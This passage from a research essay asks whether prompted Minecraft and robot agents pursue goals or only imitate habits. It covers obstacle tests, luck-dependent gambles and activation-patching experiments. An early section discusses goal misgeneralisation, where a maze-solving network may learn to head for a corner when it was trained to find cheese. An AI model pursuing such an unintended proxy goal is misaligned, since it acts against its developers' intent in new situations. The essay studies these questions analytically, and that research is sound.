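The argument also applies poorly to STEVE-1 when guidance is on. In the wood example, a strongly guided agent chops far more often than the players who got wood. It no longer predicts what those players would do, so its accuracy at prediction in training is weak evidence of how it will act.

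Researchers who write about goal misgeneralisation instead infer an agent's goal from its behaviour in new situations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes 15 networks trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a top-right region of the maze, which ranged from one square to 15 by 15 squares depending on the network. For the network trained with the single square, going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward, so researchers can tell which it learned only by testing it in a maze with the cheese elsewhere.

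MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure has this weakness, because it describes behaviour only in the situations where someone measured it. They suggest that changing the situation might separate true goals from spurious ones, since a true goal should keep predicting what the agent does. The same approach could help show whether a prompt changes the agent's objective or only its context.

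### Blocking the usual route

An agent steered by a goal should look for another way when the usual one fails, whereas an agent repeating whatever normally follows the prompt should carry on with the usual moves. To test this, a team could wall off the nearest tree with sand, prompt the agent for wood and see whether it digs through.

The obstacle would have to be unusual, because players walk around fences and a good imitator would learn to do the same. The team would also need to confirm that the agent can dig through sand when prompted to. Otherwise a failure could just mean that the agent lacks the skill.

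The closest tests so far come from robotics. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, describe a robot model that reliably puts a can of alphabet soup into a basket. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the robot put the soup on the floor. They also cite earlier tests in which small changes in the objects' positions reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero. A newer model, π0.5, succeeded at most 38% of the time.

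The basket was visible and its new position required only a small adjustment, so these failures look more like repeated movements than pursuit of a goal. But the robots learned from a few nearly identical demonstrations, which they could imitate with little need to connect their movements to what they saw. Minecraft players start in a different world every time, so an agent that memorised one path to one tree would predict their actions very badly.

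### Making a habit costly

If a team changed the game so that picking a flower made every nearby tree vanish for ten seconds, and gave the agent some way of knowing this, the possible explanations for the agent's behaviour would lead to different predictions.

An agent that relies on associations stored from the recordings should still pick flowers in 14% of its choices, because picking them did no harm in the recordings. An agent that applies the conditioning formula with the new probabilities should stop picking them completely, because no one who picks a flower can now get wood in time.

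An agent with a fixed reward for wood and a penalty for departing from habit would do something in between. If the reward is 2.75, its policy is proportional to *p*(*a* | *o*) exp(2.75 × chance of wood). In the ordinary meadow, this policy has the same probabilities as the prompted policy, to within rounding. After the change, the agent would still pick flowers about 9% of the time, because the penalty for giving up the habit entirely would exceed the reward from the extra wood.

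| What produces the agent's choices | Flower-picking in the ordinary meadow | After flowers rule out wood |
|---|---|---|
| Associations stored from the recordings | 14% | 14% |
| A fixed reward for wood and a cost for departing from habit | 14% | 9% |
| Conditioning on wood, with the new chances | 14% | 0% |
| A desire for wood and nothing else | 0% | 0% |

In this example, the agent that only conditions on the goal drops the harmful habit more completely than the agent whose objective is to get wood but which still tends to follow habit. So a drop in flower-picking would show that the agent takes account of consequences, but it wouldn't by itself show that the prompt had given it an objective.

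No one appears to have published a test like this on a prompted game agent. Penalising detours in reinforcement learning isn't a substitute, because that training changes the weights, and the test is meant to measure the effect of the prompt alone.

### Outcomes that depend on luck

Luck can reveal when an agent copies successful people without regard to why they succeeded. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested agents that learn to predict the next action in a recording from the total reward that followed it. At test time, the user asks for a high reward and the agent takes the actions it predicts. This resembles hindsight relabelling, with a reward in place of a goal.

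In a simple game, a player chooses among two gambles and a safe option that always pays 1. The recorded players made each choice a third of the time. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. Of the players who received exactly 1, two-thirds chose the safe option and one-third chose this gamble and got lucky. An agent trained to imitate these players and asked for a reward of 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the agent already predicts those players correctly.

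An agent whose objective was to earn money would behave differently, even if it were penalized for departing from the recorded choices. With a penalty weight of 1, it would prefer the safe option to this gamble by about 33 to 1. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that the agent's objective is to earn reward.

It doesn't rule out every objective. The proof above still applies to a single choice, so the agent's behaviour also fits the objective of making a payment of exactly 1 more likely, with the usual penalty for departing from habit. That objective ignores how much the agent loses when the gamble fails, and it would be strange for anyone to want it.

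Paster and colleagues found the same weakness in trained agents. The table shows each method's best average result, where 1 is the highest expected result any policy could achieve. CQL is a standard method that learns the value of each action. ESPER, the team's own method, groups recordings by the part of the outcome that the player controlled, then prompts the agent with a high average reward for a group.

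| Game | Asking for a high reward | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The team prove that an agent trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing the goal tells you nothing more about how chance events will turn out. Levine explains the problem as one of false optimism, because conditioning a whole course of play on success assumes that the agent has some control over luck, which makes it willing to take risks. He corrects this by holding the game's probabilities fixed and changing only the policy. Over a whole episode, conditioning is therefore exactly equivalent to ordinary reward-seeking with a penalty for departing from habit only when the agent's actions fully determine what happens.

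A Minecraft version would be easy to build. One path could always lead to a chest of logs, and another could lead to a chest of logs half the time and a pit of lava the other half. If players in the recordings chose the paths equally often, an ideal imitator prompted for logs would take the dangerous path a third of the time. Someone who wanted logs and wanted to stay alive would avoid that path. None of the published tests of prompted Minecraft agents seems to include such a choice.

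### Changing the agent's internal state

The most direct way to look for an internal goal is to change the network's activity while leaving the prompt alone. If the network contains a representation of "get wood", inserting that representation into an agent prompted for dirt should make the agent look for a tree, wherever the nearest one is.

Grant and colleagues ran a version of this test on robots. They recorded a model's internal activity during one task, then used it to overwrite the model's activity when it was given a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The effect was much weaker in two other models, SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%).

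The robots reproduced the old movements largely regardless of the scene in front of them. In tests on a physical arm, the team moved the block from the recording by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs, the arm still went to the block's old position, where it either grasped the wrong block or closed on empty air. The copied activity evidently encoded something closer to "move to this spot" than "pick up that block".

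The researchers mostly overwrote late layers in the part of the network that generates movement, where one would expect movements to be represented. A goal could still be represented earlier, in the part that processes the instruction and the image. In models where these parts are separate, injecting activity from another instruction in the same scene steered the model towards the other object. But each object stayed in the same place, so this result can't show whether the injected activity encoded a goal or a location.

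Other work has changed the choice of object more directly. According to a survey by Grant and colleagues, Swann and colleagues steered which object π0.5 picked on a real robot by adjusting internal features while the prompt was empty. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) found directions in the internal activity of four robot models that reliably alter their outputs without retraining. Many of these controls affect how a robot moves. For example, the features in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) include speed and direction, and slowing a robot down does not change its goal.

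A change in the agent's actions is not enough to show that a goal has transferred. In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced a robot model's internal activity with activity from a run with a different instruction. The model's predicted actions changed, but the team could not establish that the change was towards the other instruction's goal. The test covered only predictions, and the robot did not act on them.

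The same team checked whether a robot's behaviour matched its plan, using models that predict a video of what the robot is about to do. In some runs, the robot in the video and the real one went for the same wrong object. Such a robot acts consistently, as if it had a goal, but the goal didn't come from the prompt.

This seems to be common among the robots Li and colleagues tested. From each of 1,000 starting positions, they asked for every available object in turn. Ten trained models followed all the instructions from only 3.9% of the positions, while picking objects at random would have achieved 16%. A model can score below chance if it has a fixed preference for one object, because it then fails whenever the instruction names another. An agent built on GPT-6, a general-purpose model, reached 88% on the same scenes, so the instructions were clear enough to follow. The prompt had so little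 influence on which object most of the robot models chose that it can hardly have set their objective.

Searching for the parts of a network that change most with the prompt may miss parts that strongly affect the agent's actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 by copying internal activity between runs. In GR00T N1.7, words for directions had large effects on the robot's actions but barely changed the model's internal representations.

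Knowing what an agent believes about its surroundings would help too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that behaviour alone can't show whether an agent is pursuing a goal, since an agent with a mistaken map may act sensibly on its beliefs and still fail. The paper decodes a map of a small grid world from the internal activity of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, and compares the model's moves with both that map and the real one. A similar decoder for VPT could show whether the network represented a tree trunk where the villager was standing.
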